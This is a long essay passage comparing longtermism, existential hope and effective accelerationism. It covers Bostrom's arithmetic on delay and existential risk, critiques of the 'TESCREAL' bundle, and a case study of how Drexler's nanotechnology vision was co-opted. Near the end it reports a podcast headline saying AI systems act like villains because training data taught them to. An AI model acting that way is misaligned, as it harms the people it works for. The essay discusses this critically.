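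Both sides also want many more people. Andreessen calls the planet "dramatically underpopulated" and thinks it could easily hold 50 billion people. MacAskill worries about falling birth rates and suggests that AGI could do the work of the missing researchers. He holds that a civilisation twice as large is twice as good, but only if its people are sufficiently well off. The mocking answer to Andreessen quotes a joke that America has room for another 46 trillion people if they are ground into powder and stored in silos, which illustrates why MacAskill's condition matters.

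The end of disease is the image that Foresight shares most clearly. Of the twelve pieces in Existential Hope's newsletter between mid-April and mid-June 2026, three have titles about ageing, chronic disease or fertility, including "When aging becomes optional". No title mentions space or the Kardashev scale. In the first episode of Foresight Institute's *Existential Hope Podcast*, Foresight's co-founder Christine Peterson said she would be surprised if people couldn't make major improvements to health and longevity within a hundred years. The future being that Bostrom imagines goes much further, and regards any death before the heat death of the universe as premature if the life is good.

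Bostrom and Verdon disagree about energy more than the table suggests. Both start from entropy, which rises as energy spreads into forms that nobody can use. Verdon admires civilisation because it uses up energy faster than anything else does, and he treats growth in energy use as the measure of success. Bostrom values energy because it could support lives. He complains that suns are "illuminating and heating empty rooms". Those suns already increase entropy, so his objection is that their energy supports nobody. Some people who like the image don't go as far as Verdon. One line in the discussion under *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* on LessWrong reads "Kardashev maxxing is cool but I don't see it as the greatest good".

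Some images appear on only one side. Bostrom's future beings feel so much pleasure that they "sprinkle it in our tea", and their minds are large enough to read every library in the blink of an eye. In *Deep Utopia*, he asks what would give life meaning once technology had solved all practical problems. Verdon describes a universe with a will of its own and a free market of competing AIs that keep one another in check. Foresight's newsletter has pieces on political polarisation and teaching AI empathy, which have no obvious counterpart in the letter or the e/acc posts.

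*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, by the movement's founders, also contrasts e/acc's indifference to biology with transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to go beyond human limits. But Torres points out that most transhumanists have no attachment to biology either. Bostrom's letter-writer advises people to move their minds "to more durable media" and speaks partly for artificial persons who don't exist yet. Ord has written that "forever preserving humanity as it is now may also squander our legacy".

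### The same stars, opposite policies

The resemblance between e/acc and longtermism is close, but it is a poor guide to which policies their supporters want. Ozy Brennan points out in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, and Andreessen both expect minds descended from humanity to spread across the stars. Yet Yudkowsky wants governments to halt AI research indefinitely, while Andreessen wants nobody to slow it down. Ord, who envisions a "vast and glorious" future, thinks the United States and China could eventually agree not to build superintelligence. According to a summary of his views, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, he expects the danger to become much easier to see as systems approach that threshold.

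Images of abundance are shared in much the same way. *The Digital Tech Broligarchy's Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction* (Boucher and McAvan, 2026) discusses the Culture novels of Iain M. Banks, a left-wing writer. Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Jeff Bezos and Sam Altman have all named these books as favourites, though their politics are very different from his.

Both parties in each pair may have thought the picture through and still favor different policies. Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* shows that a single calculation can support either policy, depending on one term.

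### Lives lost per second

Bostrom begins by asking how many people could live in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, if humanity settled it. He gives two estimates. The first assumes that computers could run simulated minds whose experiences are like ours:

1. The supercluster contains about 10¹³ stars.
2. With advanced technology, the energy and matter around one star could power about 10⁴² computing operations per second, which makes 10⁵⁵ for the whole supercluster.
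3. A human brain performs roughly 10¹⁷ operations per second, so 10³⁸ minds could run at once.
4. If each life lasts about a century, every century of delay loses 10³⁸ possible lives. A century has about 3 × 10⁹ seconds, so this is roughly 10²⁹ lives per second.

The second estimate is for readers who don't believe in simulated minds. If an average star could support ten billion ordinary humans, the supercluster could hold 10²³ of them, and each second of delay would lose more than ten trillion lives. Bostrom says the exact figures hardly matter as long as they are huge.

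Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste" first argues that bringing the settlement of space forward by one second would do more good than almost any charity. An e/acc advocate could make the same argument. Bostrom then considers the possibility that humanity never settles space at all, perhaps because it has gone extinct.

His comparison is easier to follow as a formula. Let P be the probability that humanity eventually settles the supercluster, T the number of years for which the stars remain usable, D the delay in years, and N the number of lives each year of settlement supports. The expected number of lives is then

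P × (T − D) × N.

Galaxies last for billions of years. If the time available is one billion years, a delay of ten million years uses up 1% of it. If humanity is otherwise almost certain to succeed, raising its chance of success by one percentage point makes up for that delay. If the chance starts at only 50%, the extra point raises it by a fiftieth and makes up for a delay of almost twenty million years. This is why Bostrom says that cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of "over 10 million years", and that reducing this risk should be a utilitarian's first, second, third and fourth priority.

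On the same assumptions, a ten-year delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk by one in a hundred million. But if we count only people alive today, the same delay might have to lower the risk of extinction by several percentage points.

The arithmetic depends on caring about all future years equally. If people discount the future by 1% a year, each year of delay lowers the value of everything after it by about 1%, so reducing risk by one percentage point justifies only about one year of delay. The arithmetic also depends on counting it as a loss if possible people never exist, which many people reject.

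### Dropping the risk term

Someone who thinks nothing we do will change P can raise the expected number of lives only by reducing D. That number is highest when D is zero, so every second of delay matters again. Verdon comes close to this view when he says that an existential catastrophe from AGI has a "zero or near zero probability".

But even a "near zero" risk can justify delay. Suppose the probability of catastrophe is one in a million and ten years of safety research would halve it. Waiting those ten years would reduce the risk by one in two million, which is fifty times the reduction needed to justify the delay on Bostrom's arithmetic. An accelerationist who accepts the cosmic numbers and still opposes delay has to be extremely confident that AI is safe, or that waiting wouldn't make it safer.

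A better argument for speed is that delay itself lowers P. Verdon writes that "deceleration is the real killer". MacAskill makes the related point that technological stagnation could increase the risk of extinction or permanent collapse. Bostrom's 2026 paper mentions a model by Leopold Aschenbrenner in which humanity is advanced enough to build doomsday technologies but isn't yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection. In that model, faster growth can increase the chance of long-run survival, because humanity gets through the dangerous period sooner.

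If that is right, a longtermist should want some kinds of technology to develop faster. Whether AGI is one of them depends on how its dangers compare with those it would remove. The figure of 10²⁹ lives makes that question more important but doesn't help answer it.

Bostrom's subtitle refers to the loss from delay, but the meaning of "astronomical waste" has since changed. According to *Astronomical waste*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, people who use the phrase in arguments for longtermism now usually mean the loss if humanity never expands. Longtermists have mostly kept the paper's argument about risk rather than its argument about delay.

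### Superintelligence for people now alive

Bostrom's 2003 paper also considered a "person-affecting" view, on which our obligations are to people who exist now or will come to exist, and failing to create a happy person harms nobody. This view gives a stronger reason to hurry, because people alive today can only enjoy a future without ageing if it arrives before they die. Bostrom concluded that someone who holds it would have to weigh the risk of dying of old age against the risk of a catastrophe. His 2026 paper quantifies this tradeoff.

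He objects to comparing the development of superintelligence to Russian roulette, because not developing it isn't safe either when about 170,000 people die every day. He prefers to compare humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who has to decide whether and when to have a dangerous operation.

In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence. With it, medicine keeps everybody's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching immediately has a probability x of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy as long as

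(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

The 97% figure is easy to misuse. Bostrom notes that x could also stand for the expected share of the population that dies. Then a launch that was certain to kill 97% of people would still pass the test, because 3% of 1,400 is 42. Almost nobody would accept this, which shows that average life expectancy alone is a bad way to decide whether to launch. The paper doesn't propose using it alone, and goes on to add several complications.

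The first is that people can wait while researchers make the system safer. Suppose safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year. Under Bostrom's formula, the best time to launch is then when the risk of killing everyone has fallen to about 19%. Waiting another year would reduce that risk by roughly two percentage points. But about 2.5% of people would die during that year, and an immediate launch would have had an 81% chance of saving them, so waiting would also lose an expected 2% of people. If the risk starts at 20%, the best delay is about eight months, and if it starts at 50%, about nine years.

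Discounting the future at 3% a year generally makes waiting more attractive, because the extra centuries count for less, but a much better quality of life after the launch makes it less so. People who value their next ten years more than an extra decade in the distant future should be somewhat more cautious.

Bostrom also thinks safety researchers will learn fastest once they have the actual system to study. In many versions of his model, the best plan is therefore to reach AGI quickly and then wait months or a few years before deploying it fully. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

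Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, regards Bostrom's paper as an argument for AI accelerationism, a position he calls abhorrent in present circumstances in *Full speed ahead*. The label fits Bostrom's advice about reaching AGI but not his advice about what to do next, since Andreessen would hardly support pausing for several years before deploying a finished system. Bostrom also lists fourteen ways in which pausing, or campaigning for a pause, could do harm, such as by driving the work into military programs, and says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

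*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* also doesn't show that he has changed his mind since 2003, because he has changed whose interests he counts. His 2003 paper had already said that counting only existing people should make speed more important. He leaves the view that includes future generations for later, and the forum version adds that this work "might never get done". On LessWrong, one commenter expected people to remember the paper's surgery comparison and forget its assumptions. The reply was that the person-affecting view could be one part of a more complicated morality, and that it is useful to work out what each part implies.

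The paper also implies that people can want to end ageing without wanting AGI soon. Bostrom says that if we became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years even without AGI, it might make sense to wait 50 years for AGI, since most people could expect to live to see it. Foresight's interest in making ageing optional could therefore support a far longer delay than most pause campaigners want.

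### From shared pictures to shared politics

Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru have given the resemblance a name, the "TESCREAL bundle". The letters stand for seven overlapping ideologies:

- transhumanism
- extropianism and cosmism, which both favour settling space and creating new kinds of minds
- singularitarianism, the expectation that people will build a superhuman intelligence fairly soon
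- rationalism, the community that Yudkowsky founded to improve how people reason
- effective altruism
- longtermism

*The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's institute, DAIR, presents her 2024 paper with Torres as an explanation of why companies are trying to build AGI. Gebru and Torres trace the goal to the twentieth-century eugenics movement, which also hoped to improve the human species. Andreessen's Twitter profile once described him as a "TESCREAList", according to Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*.

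The label fits him, but it is harder to say whether it tells us anything about people who want to slow AI down. Torres argues that it does, because they and the accelerationists both want civilisation to become as large as possible and believe that whether it does depends on AGI. Torres calls their disagreement over speed a "family dispute". On a map of ideologies five feet wide, Torres would put accelerationism and effective altruism about an inch apart, and both about three feet from people who work on present harms such as biased algorithms and worker exploitation. Torres also fears that a paradise on this scale could justify almost any sacrifice by people alive today.

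Torres maps groups by their beliefs about the distant future. If we mapped them by what they want governments to do about AI next year, Torres would be close to Yudkowsky, because, as Brennan notes, Torres supports a moratorium on AI research that could be permanent. Andreessen would be far from both.

Brennan doesn't deny that Yudkowsky and Andreessen share assumptions. A medieval peasant who learned about American politics would correctly notice that Republicans and Democrats agree about voting, free criticism of rulers and equality before the law. We could usefully call these shared beliefs "liberal democracy", but they would tell us very little about what either party would do about taxes. Brennan thinks Torres too often treats people who accept one of the seven ideologies as though they accepted all of them. For example, many effective altruists worry about AI without being transhumanists.

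This is a good answer to the guilt-by-association argument that Foresight must want what Andreessen wants because both hope to cure ageing. It is a weaker answer to the historical claim that these ideologies led people to start building AGI. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, an illustrated introduction to the paper, concentrates on that historical claim. In a note on the data behind the guide, Globaia says that not everyone associated with the ideologies holds all these views, and that many people who work on AI don't know how close they are to them. Similarities between Bostrom's letter and an e/acc post can't settle the historical question either way, since two people can want the same thing without one having persuaded the other.

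Brennan also overstates the case in places, concluding that Torres rejects technological progress completely from passages that call for slowing or halting innovation and ending economic growth. Brennan admits that Torres may have phrased these views more strongly than they hold them. Still, Brennan fairly asks what would happen to premature babies in intensive care, and Torres gives few details of the society they would prefer.

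*Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) makes a more careful criticism, aimed at researchers who study existential risk. It describes a "techno-utopian approach" that dominates the field and rests on three beliefs. The first is transhumanism, which offers the hope of better kinds of beings. The second is total utilitarianism, the view that we should create as much well-being as possible, which means as many happy beings as possible. The third is strong longtermism, which gives these beings' interests priority over ours in at least some decisions.

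Cremer and Kemp think the effect is clearest in Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe, which includes a permanent failure to reach the highest feasible level of technology. Under this definition, if humanity lived sustainably and fairly on Earth for a billion years without major technological progress, that would be an existential catastrophe, in the same category as a nuclear war that killed everyone next month. They suspect that most people would find this strange.

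Cremer and Kemp count Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition, from the paper that introduced existential hope, as a reworking of the same approach. This criticism is less convincing, because the definition refers to lost expected value but leaves open what is valuable. Someone who thinks a fair, sustainable Earth is the best possible future could use it and count the settlement of space as the catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp would answer that an abstract definition makes it easier for researchers to slip in their own values unnoticed. That can happen, but researchers who use an abstract definition can still prevent it by stating their values.

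Cremer and Kemp's main complaint is that very few people hold all three beliefs. In one survey, under a quarter of philosophers identified as consequentialists, a broader group that includes utilitarians. When the World Transhumanist Association surveyed its members in 2007, 90% of the 760 who answered were men, and their median age was in the early thirties. Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that an unpopular view may be correct. They object to giving it so much influence over decisions that affect everyone, especially when it appeals to the field's wealthy funders. They would like researchers to separate the study of how catastrophes happen from the question of what makes extinction bad, and to let a much wider range of people judge which risks are worth taking.

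This doesn't make existential-risk researchers accelerationists, and Cremer and Kemp don't say it does. But it raises a problem for anyone who publishes hopeful visions, because a person can be cautious about how quickly humanity expands into space without having asked whether other people want that expansion.

### Ownership, access and refusal

The future being who narrates Bostrom's "Letter from Utopia" declines to give political advice, while granting that politics may be decisive, and says that Utopia is not "a form of social organization". Because the letter leaves out who owns the machines, it can appeal to both socialists and venture capitalists.

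Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Peaceful Anarcho-Accelerationism*, takes it as established that machines could in principle do all human work, and argues that the important question is who will control them. He wants communities to own and govern the whole system in common, including the energy supply and the factories. Mother Jones reports that Beff Jezos, by contrast, has called giving to charity a waste and advised people to invest in inspiring startups instead. Both men want full automation, but a worker who lost her job to it would have very different prospects under each man's approach.

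Access matters just as much in medicine. *How to Live Forever and Get Rich Doing It* (Friend, 2025) profiles Peter Diamandis, who has been a guest on Foresight's podcast. It also describes investors who see a chance of huge returns in making death optional. Centauri Dreams' *Do You Really Want to Live Forever?* (2024) discusses the writer Ted Chiang's worry that medical immortality would make wealth inequality much worse.

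Bostrom's simple model assumes that everyone who survives the launch of superintelligence gets 1,400 years. If only a tenth of people can afford the treatment and the others still have 40 years left, average life expectancy after a successful launch is 176 years (0.1 × 1,400 + 0.9 × 40). A launch then raises the average as long as the risk of killing everyone is below 77%. But nine people out of ten get 40 years with or without superintelligence, so any risk at all is a loss for them.

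The same problem affects Bostrom's argument that the old, the sick and the poor should generally want an earlier launch. He says they have less to lose by gambling and less time to wait for better odds, so a society that gives priority to the worst-off should move faster. This conclusion follows only if these groups receive the benefits. Bostrom mentions that the leading country and the people who take part in a successful launch might gain more than others, but he sets such questions aside.

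Some people don't want the benefits. Ashton Applewhite, in *I Hope I Get Old Before I Die*, argues that trying to stay young is both futile and bad for people. Bostrom considers a related view he calls the "full cup", in which a life of about seventy years is complete and more years add little. Anyone who holds this view should want to wait much longer for AGI. Bostrom thinks it mostly reflects how unpleasant old age is now, and cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over. More than two-thirds of them would give up at most a month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. That is good evidence against deciding for old people that they have lived long enough, but little evidence about whether they would want another thousand years.

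These calculations give little weight to the preferences of people who don't want to settle space. If everyone alive voted to stay on Earth and live modestly, the argument in *Astronomical Waste* would count the result as the loss of more than ten trillion lives a second. Bostrom's future being claims to write its letter "on behalf of all my contemporaries", and the letter includes none who regret how things turned out. Miah (2007) picked up on the claim to speak for others in *Letter to Utopia, v1.0*, a reply addressed to posthumanity.

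A hopeful vision could accommodate such people by including the option to refuse. That is fairly easy with medicine, since a man who declines treatment for ageing doesn't stop his neighbour from taking it. It is much harder with superintelligence, because a system his neighbour launches might kill him too.

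## Co-optation, common ancestry and alliance

Nineteen years before anyone called themselves an effective accelerationist (e/acc), Nick Bostrom calculated how many lives the Virgo Supercluster could hold. E/acc writers who later discussed the same stars may have taken his idea and adapted it to their own purposes. They may instead have read the same science fiction, allied with people who think as he does, or reached the idea independently. Only the first would be co-optation or give anyone a grievance.

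### From the Tennessee Valley to Vermont

The sociologist Philip Selznick gave co-optation its classic definition in 1949, in a study of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency that built dams in the American South. In this original sense, an organisation co-opts outsiders when it brings them into its leadership or policymaking to avert a threat to its stability or existence. The agency gave established farming interests a say in its agricultural program and got their political support in return. Their influence also led the agency to retreat from some of its conservation plans.

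William Gamson looked at the same process from the outsiders' side. Giugni (1998), in *Was It Worth the Effort?*, describes how Gamson followed 53 American protest groups active between 1800 and 1945 and measured their success in two ways. He asked whether the authorities came to accept a group as a legitimate voice, and whether the people it spoke for gained any new advantages. Gamson named the four possible combinations:

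| | New advantages | No new advantages |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | Full response | Co-optation |
| Not accepted | Preemption | Collapse |

A co-opted group is included in decision-making but gains nothing from it. Holdo and Bengtsson add in *Non-Cooptation as Strategy* that such a group stops looking independent, so it loses its legitimacy and eventually its political relevance.

These definitions are about people, but a hopeful vision can also be misused without involving its author. Burke and Bernstein (2014), in *How the Right Usurped the Queer Agenda*, extended the concept to language. On their account, opponents co-opt a movement's discourse when they adopt parts of its content "while subverting its intent". They found that conservative opponents of LGBT rights in Vermont had done this to queer activists. For example, an activist might argue that the state should stop favouring married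 couples over everybody else. An opponent of same-sex marriage could repeat her argument almost word for word, and she could then hardly make it without seeming to help him. Burke and Bernstein report that queer positions became harder to hold and that queer arguments became less common in both the mainstream and the alternative LGBT press.

Put together, this research suggests four tests for a claim that somebody has co-opted a hopeful vision:

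1. The idea belonged to one group first.
2. A party with different aims took it up.
3. That party dropped the conditions the first group had attached.
4. The first group lost force or credit as a result.

If a lobbyist quotes a scenario's cures, leaves out its regulator and convinces nobody, the case meets every test for co-optation except the one that requires a loss. Such co-optation is harmless, but the sociologists became interested in co-optation because of the harm it can do.

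Loss is also the hardest thing to prove, because a group that declines after others borrow its language may have been declining anyway. Giugni illustrates the difficulty of proving cause with the Brent Spar, an oil installation that Shell planned to dispose of at sea in 1995. Greenpeace called a boycott, sales fell, and Shell gave up the plan. He points out that even in this seemingly clear case, someone else may have changed the company's mind behind the scenes.

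Co-optation requires that the two sides have different aims, but people who feel their ideas have been taken tend to assume this without checking. A civil servant who borrows Foresight's language because she agrees with it hasn't co-opted it. Striedinger (2017), in *How organizational research can avoid the pitfalls of a co-optation perspective*, warns that when researchers apply the concept to feminist demands inside large organisations, they can miss how complicated such change is and set potential allies against each other.

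### Other ways to end up alike

If the borrowing is innocent or never happened, the resemblance needs another explanation. Each candidate should leave different traces:

| Explanation | What should turn up |
|---|---|
| Co-optation | A traceable borrowing with the conditions missing, and usually a complaint |
| Common ancestry | An older source or circle that both groups drew on |
| Willing alliance | Joint projects from which each side gets something, with the other's consent |
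| Independent convergence | The same ideas among people who had no contact |

Co-optation, common ancestry and alliance can occur together. Two groups that draw on the same tradition may become allies, and one may later cheat the other. But common ancestry counts against a charge of co-optation, because neither group owned the idea first. Consent also counts against it, at least while the conditions of that consent are met.

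### How Foresight lost "nanotechnology"

The Foresight Institute has experienced co-optation before. Its co-founder Eric Drexler did more than anyone to popularize nanotechnology, and a large government program then developed under that name without involving him.

Drexler's idea was molecular manufacturing. In a 1981 paper he argued that engineers who could design proteins could use them to build tiny machines, that those machines could build better ones, and that eventually machines would assemble materials to exact atomic specifications. His 1986 book *Engines of Creation* described a whole society based on this idea, with clean factories, cell repair and machines that copy themselves. Drexler's optimism came with conditions from the beginning. Foresight also began in 1986, and according to Foresight Institute's *The Ultimate Manufacturing Technology*, its founding theme paired the benefits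 of such technologies with strategies for avoiding careless or malicious misuse.

In *Will Small be Beautiful?* (2005), the historian W. Patrick McCray traces how politicians used Drexler's ideas about nanotechnology. In 1992 Drexler told a Senate hearing led by Al Gore that molecule-by-molecule control could make manufacturing cleaner and more efficient than any known method, and Gore was enthusiastic. A few years later Mihail Roco, a mechanical engineer, began promoting a research program without the exaggerated claims. President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative in January 2000, and by 2004 federal agencies were distributing almost a billion dollars a year. McCray describes Drexler and his colleagues as the vanguard of a movement that brought government money to more conventional research.

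Nanotechnology was co-opted largely through its official definition, which covered research on structures between 1 and 100 nanometres across that behave in new ways because of their size. Much ordinary chemistry and materials science could qualify, and the main early products were stain-resistant trousers and improved cosmetics. Drexler (2004), in *Nanotechnology*, complained that specialists had used the broader meaning to give unrelated work some of the glamour of atom-by-atom construction. He said the leaders of this funding coalition then tried to narrow the word again to exclude the original vision, partly because they feared that public worry about its dangers would threaten their grants.

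Drexler was not a neutral witness, but an episode in Congress supports him. An early version of the 2003 nanotechnology bill ordered a study of whether molecular manufacturing was feasible. The final version ordered a study of "molecular self-assembly", which chemists had already achieved. According to The New Atlantis, an official of the NanoBusiness Alliance, which represented companies in the field, admitted that the group had asked Senator John McCain's staff to have the original study removed. The study might have vindicated or discredited Drexler, and an industry sure he was wrong had little reason to prevent it. In remarks published by Nanotechnology Now, Christine Peterson, Foresight's president and other co-founder, blamed "entrenched interests" and said that "Science progresses, retirement by retirement."

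The four tests can be applied to this case. The aims plainly differed, since Drexler wanted assemblers and most of the grant-holders wanted to continue their own research. Some of his conditions disappeared too, though less completely than he implied. The 2003 Act paid for studies of nanotechnology's ethical, legal and social effects, so its supporters hadn't abandoned caution in general, but they had dropped assemblers and the particular danger that came with them. They kept the vision of a splendid future. At a 2002 meeting of the National Science Foundation, participants talked about nanotechnology merging with biology and computing, and Roco, who managed programs at the foundation, has imagined the merger bringing a new renaissance.

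Drexler's loss is well documented. In *The incredible shrinking man*, the journalist Regis (2004) called him an outcast from the industry he had inspired, and a later article in The New Atlantis reported that none of the federal research money had gone to his kind of nanotechnology. Even the basic experiments that the National Research Council recommended in 2006 had gone unfunded. But some of the damage came earlier: in 1991, nine years before the initiative, a Stanford engineering professor said that nobody should take Drexler seriously because he was "too far out". Scientists who thought his machines were impossible would have avoided his work no matter how Congress used his vocabulary.

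The 2004 article in The New Atlantis claimed that without Drexler nobody would have heard of nanotechnology and Congress wouldn't have funded it. McCray (2012) is more careful in *California Dreamin'*. He thinks the laboratories would be doing the research anyway, perhaps under another name or in a more fragmented way. That seems right to me about the science, and it still leaves Drexler with credit for nanotechnology's appeal, which was what mattered in Washington.

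Who came first is an awkward test of co-optation here, because Drexler had predecessors. The physicist Richard Feynman had talked about building at the atomic scale in 1959, and the word "nanotechnology" first appeared in the proceedings of a Japanese conference in 1974. Hardly anyone noticed Feynman's talk until Drexler and others revived it. Yet the initiative's supporters traced their field back to Feynman, who had a Nobel Prize but had never worked on nanotechnology. This let them claim the vision's heritage while leaving Drexler out. *Nanotechnology was the AI of the 2000s. What can we learn?* describes Clinton's speech, which quoted Feynman directly, as the moment the vision became official. Drexler then invoked Feynman too, calling his own idea "the Feynman vision".

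This was co-optation of a vision's language and appeal, as Burke and Bernstein use the term. It wasn't co-optation in Gamson's sense, since nobody offered Drexler a seat, and his outcome fits Gamson's category of "collapse". It also wasn't permanent. Foresight Institute's *A brief history of nanotechnology* reports that an office of the US Department of Energy promoted atomically precise manufacturing three decades after *Engines of Creation*. The people who pushed Drexler aside were chemists, officials and a trade association, so advocates of hopeful AI visions who watch only for accelerationists may overlook other groups that could do the same to them.

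### What e/acc borrowed

Effective accelerationism (e/acc) took its name from effective altruism, a term that had been in use for about a decade. The two movements have sharply opposed aims for AI. *The paradox of AI accelerationism and the promise of public interest AI* (2025), an editorial in *Science*, describes e/acc as a movement that defines itself against people who want slow, cautious development. A good share of those people are effective altruists. E/acc also dropped what "effective" had stood for, which was comparing ways of doing good and asking for evidence about each.

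The name e/acc is better described as mockery of the effective altruists than as co-optation. It is a joke at their expense, and the joke works only if the audience can tell the two groups apart. In Vermont, by contrast, the borrowed arguments did harm because they sounded sincere. The altruists' reputation did suffer from late 2022, but the obvious cause was the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange run by Sam Bankman-Fried, one of their best-known donors.

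The case for co-optation fails earlier with "techno-optimism", because the term belonged to nobody. Philosophers, economists and journalists had all used it before Marc Andreessen put it in the title of his manifesto. He may still have made it less useful to everyone else. A month later Vitalik Buterin titled his reply *My techno-optimism*, and the "my" suggests that the word alone now needed explaining. Michael Nielsen wrote about being a "wise" optimist. This is weak evidence, though, since Jason Crawford had objected to the word "optimist" before the manifesto came out.

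Buterin also borrowed from the accelerationists, taking e/acc's suffix for d/acc but changing the aim and removing the hostility to restraint. If the name e/acc counts as theft, d/acc probably does too, but it seems more sensible to call neither one theft.

The clearest case of co-optation in this area involves an accelerationist's idea. Andreessen took Nick Land's techno-capital machine and presented it as serving humanity, which meets the first three tests for co-optation. But Land hasn't obviously lost anything by it, and he may have gained readers.

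### Three golden ages

Foresight describes the purpose of Existential Hope as coordination towards "flourishing futures". President Trump's January 2025 executive order on AI gives "human flourishing" as one reason for American dominance in the field, and his administration's AI Action Plan that July promised a new "golden age". In an essay that summer, Sam Altman looked forward to abundant intelligence and energy. A suspicious reader could conclude that governments and companies had taken this vocabulary from existential hope.

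The vocabulary is too old and too widely used for that. "Flourishing" is a standard translation of Aristotle's word for a good life. Peter Diamandis co-wrote a book called *Abundance* in 2012, and in 2025 two journalists, Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson, published another, mostly about why America builds so little housing and infrastructure. McCray quotes a 1972 *Los Angeles Times* report on people who wanted to freeze the dead for later revival and believed that a golden age of biomedical technology was at hand. Roco used the same phrase thirty years later for his merger of nanotechnology with other sciences. Enthusiasts have repeatedly chosen it to describe a very good future, and nobody supposes that the Action Plan copied it from either of these sources.

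Independent convergence, helped by a shared English vocabulary, is the best explanation here. A charge of co-optation would need more distinctive evidence, such as an official strategy that reproduces a passage from an *AI Pathways* scenario but omits its restrictions. In nanotechnology, investigators had that kind of evidence because policy documents repeatedly quoted Feynman's talk.

Foresight could still lose something even if nobody took its language. The January 2025 order set out to remove barriers to AI development. If most people first hear "human flourishing" from officials who are removing restraints, a nonprofit that uses the phrase for a future we have to steer towards will have to explain what it means every time. It could avoid some of that by choosing words that people who want faster AI development wouldn't want to use.

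### California before e/acc

The shared images of cured disease, settled space and unlimited energy can be traced to the California of the 1970s and 1980s that McCray describes, or at least coexisted there for a long time. Many people there wanted all three at once. By the late 1970s, Timothy Leary, the psychologist famous for promoting LSD, was using the acronym SMI²LE for space migration, intelligence increase and life extension. Those goals cover much of what Bostrom and the founders of e/acc would later want.

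The more serious figure was Gerard O'Neill, a Princeton physicist who designed enormous rotating space settlements and estimated that the first would cost about $30 billion. His admirers founded the L5 Society, named after a point where gravitational forces balance, so a colony could stay in place. The society never had more than about 5,000 members, most of them single men and over two-thirds under 35. Drexler worked as O'Neill's research assistant and helped organise L5, and Peterson was also active in it. When they started Foresight, they recruited from the space movement first because they knew it best.

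Other circles soon overlapped with this one. Members of Alcor, which freezes people after death, seized on Drexler's cell-repair machines to answer the embarrassing question of how anyone would be revived. Two scientists who supported cryonics, Gerald Feinberg and the AI researcher Marvin Minsky, served on Foresight's board. So did Stewart Brand, the counterculture publisher who had promoted O'Neill's colonies. Programmers came from Xanadu, an early, unfinished attempt at something like the World Wide Web. McCray calls such groups "textual communities", meaning they were held together by reading, quoting and arguing about the same books.

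From 1988 the extropians, a transhumanist group with a magazine and later a busy mailing list, combined many of these interests into a philosophy. Their principles in the early 1990s included "boundless expansion", "dynamic optimism" and "spontaneous order" (a preference for markets and other systems that nobody directs), all three of which an e/acc supporter could endorse today.

Andreessen's list of patron saints includes the two e/acc accounts as well as Brand, who was an early Foresight director, and Feynman, after whom Foresight named its research prizes. Common ancestry therefore explains the shared images better than co-optation does. Foresight's Existential Hope program dates from 2018, so it can't have been the first to use images that Foresight's founders picked up in the 1970s.

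But Foresight is also one of the ancestors. If a founder of e/acc got his idea of material abundance from *Engines of Creation*, he left out the dangers that the book discussed at length, which would be closer to co-optation. Showing that he got it there would take reading lists, letters or interviews, and he could just as easily have got the idea from a film.

Common ancestry doesn't explain the politics well. The space movement attracted both Jerry Brown, California's Democratic governor, and Ronald Reagan, and in the early 1980s it split over putting weapons in orbit. Its members had shared a picture of the future for a decade, but that didn't predict which side they would take. The tradition also doesn't explain Land, or e/acc's theory that the universe favours whatever uses up energy fastest.

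Its heirs do share an old opponent. These enthusiasts were reacting against *The Limits to Growth*, the 1972 report for the Club of Rome, and against the view that people would have to learn to want less. Someone shaped by that dispute may take any call for restraint as a repeat of the Club of Rome's argument. Foresight's founders mostly didn't, since they worried about misuse from the start, and I suspect this is the main difference between their branch and the one that led to e/acc.

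### The podcast's guests

In June 2026 Peter Diamandis appeared on the Existential Hope podcast. The program's newsletter headlined the episode "AI acts like a sci-fi villain because we trained it that way". Diamandis also backs a prize for optimistic films. He is the obvious example for a critic who suspects an alliance between Foresight and the industry's boosters.

The headline claim that gloomy fiction teaches AI systems to misbehave would suit a nonprofit that commissions hopeful stories, because it would make those stories a kind of safety work. It would also suit anyone who would rather blame Hollywood than the companies that chose the training data.

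The other guests are weak evidence of an alliance with accelerationists. Stuart Russell's episode covers his proposal that the safest AI might be one that doesn't know what people want, since a machine that is unsure of our wishes has a reason to let us correct it. A month before the Diamandis episode, Existential Hope sent out one with Jaron Lanier, a virtual-reality pioneer who has argued for years that AI is a way of combining people's work and that we shouldn't treat it as a new kind of being. The episodes on the Foresight Institute page also include Jeremy Lent on choosing politicians by lottery, Genevieve Shea on rebuilding democracy in Poland and Hungary, and one about a board game that helps Google DeepMind plan for AI in science. Of thirteen episodes from that page and from the newsletters of April to June 2026, none has a title arguing for building AI faster.

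A guest list is weak evidence, because an interviewer can invite someone in order to disagree with him, and a title doesn't show whether she did. A varied guest list doesn't fully clear the program either, since an accelerationist might be glad to appear in a series alongside Russell and gain some of his respectability.

An hour of conversation with Diamandis is a much weaker connection than the alliances Foresight formed in its early years. Apple and Sun Microsystems sponsored its conferences. John Walker, whose company Autodesk sold design software, became a supporter after reading *Engines of Creation*. He said openly that Autodesk could position itself to benefit, because nobody could design atomically precise structures without the right software. Foresight got money and credibility, Walker got an early look at a possible market, and each knew what the other wanted.

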